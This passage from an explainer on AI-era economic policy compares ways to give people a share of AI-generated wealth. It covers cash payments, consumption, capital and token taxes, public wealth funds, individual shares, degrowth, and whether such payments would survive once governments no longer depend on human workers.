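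A cash payment can protect people from absolute disempowerment if it keeps up with the price of necessities, but it does much less about relative disempowerment. Someone who receives a comfortable monthly income from the government has no more say than before over what the machines build.

### Six ways to give people a share

Governments could get money to people in several ways, and most plans combine two or more of them.

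| Instrument | How people gain | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer | Everyone gets an equal payment | Taxes to fund it | Politicians can cut it in any budget |
| Consumption tax | Big spenders fund payments to everyone | Higher prices, more evasion | Misses firms that never pay their owners |
| Capital tax | Owners of machines fund the payments | Slower growth | Capital can move abroad |
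| AI token tax | Countries that use AI collect revenue from it | Dearer AI | Companies can run models themselves |
| Public wealth fund | The state holds shares and pays dividends | Money to buy the shares | Politicians can spend the income on other things |
| Personal capital | Each person owns shares | Money to buy the shares | People can sell them or lose them to fraud |

Giving each of about 340 million Americans $12,000 a year in cash would cost $4.1 trillion, which is roughly 12% of GDP and about half of what American governments now collect in taxes. If GDP grew tenfold, the same payment would cost 1.2% of GDP, but by then $12,000 might buy very little land or food. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour a basic income that rises with the income from capital. They expect computers and robots to earn most of this income, because AI software can spread immediately to any idle hardware,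 making hardware the scarcer of the two.

### Taxing shoppers, machines and land

Taxes on pay could not fund such a payment if labour's share collapsed. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 40% of output when labour earns half of all income, and 4.9% when it earns a twentieth.

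As long as people still buy most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. Suppose Anna can afford nine of an economy's ten loaves and Ben can afford one. A 25% tax on bread, with the revenue split equally between them, leaves her with 8.2 loaves and him with 1.8. A 900% tax leaves them with 5.4 and 4.6. Since the rate is the same whenever Anna buys her bread, the tax gives her no reason to save less. In practice, a tax near 900% would lead her to bake at home or buy smuggled bread.

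But a consumption tax only moves money between people. In the land example, people would still have only $1,000 of the $10,000, however heavily they taxed one another's consumption. The ownerless firms would pay nothing, because they buy machines and never consume. A human owner who always put off spending would also pay nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore switch to taxing capital once autonomous AI systems absorb most resources. They compare this to a harvest, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4%. If AI systems had $100 of capital that grew 10% a year before tax, a 4% tax would take about $4 in the first year and leave about $106 to keep growing.

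| Yearly tax on capital | People receive at the start | People receive after 50 years | Capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $11,739 |
| 4% | $4 | $74 | $1,842 |
| 8% | $8 | $22 | $269 |

The 8% tax pays people twice as much at first and less than a third as much later. With no tax, the machines do very well and people get nothing.

While people still own the machines, Korinek and Lockwood would keep taxes on the ordinary return to capital low, because such taxes discourage investment. They make an exception for rents, which are returns above what it takes to get someone to invest. Land is the classic case, since nobody can respond to a tax by making less of it. If ownerless firms held all the land in the example, the land would earn them $1,000 a year. A government that took this rent and gave it to people would double their income to $2,000. If people still spent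 a tenth of their income on land, their share of the land would rise from 10% to 20%.

Rent is hard to separate from other income, such as what a building on the land earns. Restrepo suggests that governments might treat computing power, like land, as a public resource. This would do more harm than treating land that way, because companies can respond by building fewer data centres.

### A tax on tokens

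Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models read and write, and companies often charge by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on these bills. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe ten cents to the government of the country where the customer lives, even if the model ran on another continent. That would matter to the many countries without large AI companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's people lose the same income whether the profits go to foreigners or to an autonomous AI.

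Irwin and colleagues say a token tax would be easy to audit, but also describe how companies could cheat. A provider might report too few tokens, split the same text into fewer tokens, or hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They propose having the cloud company that runs the model check the count, applying an average rate if the check fails, and letting auditors inspect the model itself as a last resort. They concede that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps.

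Much of this effort seems unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, inspectors need to know the bill, as they do for any sales tax. The number of tokens matters only if the government charges a fixed amount for each one.

A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines is harder to tax, because there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. They would also exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would therefore collect nothing from firms that sold only to one another.

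Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose instead to tax the value that AI and robots add inside each firm. The rate would rise if the firm replaced workers, and fall if it trained them or created new kinds of jobs. Part of the money would reduce taxes on wages, and part would go into a public fund. The tax requires someone to decide how much of each product's value came from machines, and often there is no clear answer. Suppose an AI drafts a contract and a lawyer checks it. The client pays $1,000 but would pay nothing for the draft or the check alone, so removing either the AI or the lawyer loses the full $1,000. Splitting the credit evenly is a convention, and the firm's tax bill would depend on it.

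### Owning instead of receiving

Dividends from a public fund grow with profits, so no one has to decide each year to raise them. Imas prefers such a fund to taxing AI companies, which might slow innovation. Korinek and Lockwood add that buying shares early works as insurance, because the fund gains most if AI makes the owners of capital very rich.

The main obstacle is the size of the fund. To pay everyone $12,000 a year out of a 4% return, a fund would need $300,000 per person. For the United States that is about $102 trillion, or three times its GDP. Norway's oil fund has more than $300,000 per citizen, but it supports the government's budget and doesn't pay dividends to individuals. A country without oil would have to build its fund by taxing, borrowing, or asking for shares in return for public help. Syed and colleagues suggest taking 1% to 5% of the equity of firms that receive large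 research grants, public computing or government contracts.

Giving shares directly to individuals, which economists call universal basic capital, makes it harder for a later government to redirect the income. But a person short of money might sell her shares and then have neither wages nor capital for the rest of her life. Imas would therefore forbid people to sell or trade their stakes, and admits that this is somewhat paternalistic. The ban would also limit their ownership, since owners can normally sell what they own.

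A fund can also give people influence that cash can't, because shares usually come with votes, but this depends on who casts the votes. If the state votes on behalf of 340 million people, each of them has about as much say in how the companies are run as in any other government decision.

### What governments have tried

Governments have adopted several of these instruments on a small scale, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents open an account, to be invested in a fund of mainly American shares. At a return of 7% a year, it would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. An income of 4% of that would be $135 a year, about a hundred times too little to replace wages.

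In the same year, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, with no plan to share the returns directly with citizens. The Marshall Islands began paying each citizen about $200 a quarter from a US-financed trust fund.

Taxes on automation have made less progress. In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, and the European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax. In October 2025, Senate staff working for Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large American companies.

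Taxes on foreign technology companies can also bring retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues expect a token tax to meet the same pressure, and recommend that groups of countries introduce it together. A market as large as the European Union would be harder to pressure than Canada was.

Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) compares the possible changes to the creation of the welfare state in the late nineteenth century and of modern income taxes in the early twentieth. Those reforms also followed big economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. But people who wanted them could go on strike, and governments needed their work and their taxes.

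### Whether the payments would last

Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs soldiers willing to shoot. If machines did all this, a government could ignore its people at less risk. Redistribution could then make matters worse, because people who used to fund the state would depend on it for their income, which would give it more power over them.

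The oil states of the Gulf have for decades provided their citizens with public jobs, free services and subsidised fuel, but given them little say in how the country is run. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf example shows that citizens without political power can keep receiving payments as long as their rulers find the payments useful, though rulers with an automated police force might find them less useful.

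*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that people will keep the right to vote and can use it to ban AI from critical sectors, or to let AI-run companies grow only if they have a good record. Taxing AI systems may also do less damage than taxing people, because a higher tax may lead people to work less and enjoy their free time, while an AI may have no use for leisure.

Retired people are some evidence for this view. Although they no longer work, democracies pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. But today's workers also support pensions because they expect to need them, and a government that stopped paying would face opposition from those workers too.

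Alaska has tested the promise more directly. Since 1982, it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. State law contains a formula for the payment, but since 2016, when oil revenue was low, politicians have set the amount themselves, usually well below what the formula would give. In 2025, the dividend was $1,000. Voters have kept the dividend but haven't been able to protect its size, even though they elect the people who set it and many care about it a great deal.

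Pueyo is the most pessimistic. He has argued that profits paid to people who contribute nothing would be unstable, and he expects attempts to guarantee people a share by regulation to face the same competition. Governments that compete for business have little room to impose costs on it, and they become increasingly dependent on automated firms. In the harvest example, an economy that pays its people 4% of AI capital a year is, after 50 years, less than a sixth the size of one that pays them nothing. If the larger economy belongs to a hostile neighbour, the smaller one's government may feel unable to keep paying.

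This is a serious problem for any country acting alone, though it is less certain than Pueyo suggests. Countries do not always conquer smaller neighbours. People, unlike parasites, can also defend a claim by writing it into law and controlling the courts and the police, though they would have to do so while those institutions still depended on people.

### Degrowth as an alternative

Pueyo would rather change what competition rewards than let firms grow and then redistribute a share of their gains. He belongs to the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to have smaller economies, share more and put less emphasis on material ambition. One tool he recommends is the common good balance sheet, devised by the Austrian writer Christian Felber. Each firm reports its effects on society and the environment, using measures that citizens have helped to choose, and ideally the report is checked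 by independent auditors. Customers, banks and governments would then favour firms that score well. If enough of them did, firms that paid good wages and used few resources would grow, while those that did the opposite would shrink. Pueyo hopes that the rich would support this, since AI threatens them too.

Slower growth would let people keep more of the land. If total spending only doubled and people's income rose by half, they would keep 75% of it, compared with 10% in the original example. But they could buy only 1.5 times as much of other goods, rather than ten times. A family that wants a garden might prefer slower growth, but one that needs an expensive medicine might not.

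Shrinking the economy would not by itself change who owned it. If ownerless firms received nine tenths of all income, people would receive the other tenth, whether the total was $10,000 or $100. Pueyo argues that large firms should become democratic, as Felber proposes, but a government could do that without giving up growth.

A smaller economy would also make redistribution more painful. World output is about $14,000 per person a year, so dividing it equally would greatly raise most people's incomes but drastically cut the average American's. When output is growing, poor people can gain without anyone else accepting less.

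Pueyo recognises that degrowth also faces the problem of rivals. He says governments must first bring global markets under democratic control, and all this must happen before firms and states depend too much on automated systems to turn back. Countries that could agree on that could probably also agree on a common tax on AI capital, which would require them to give up less.
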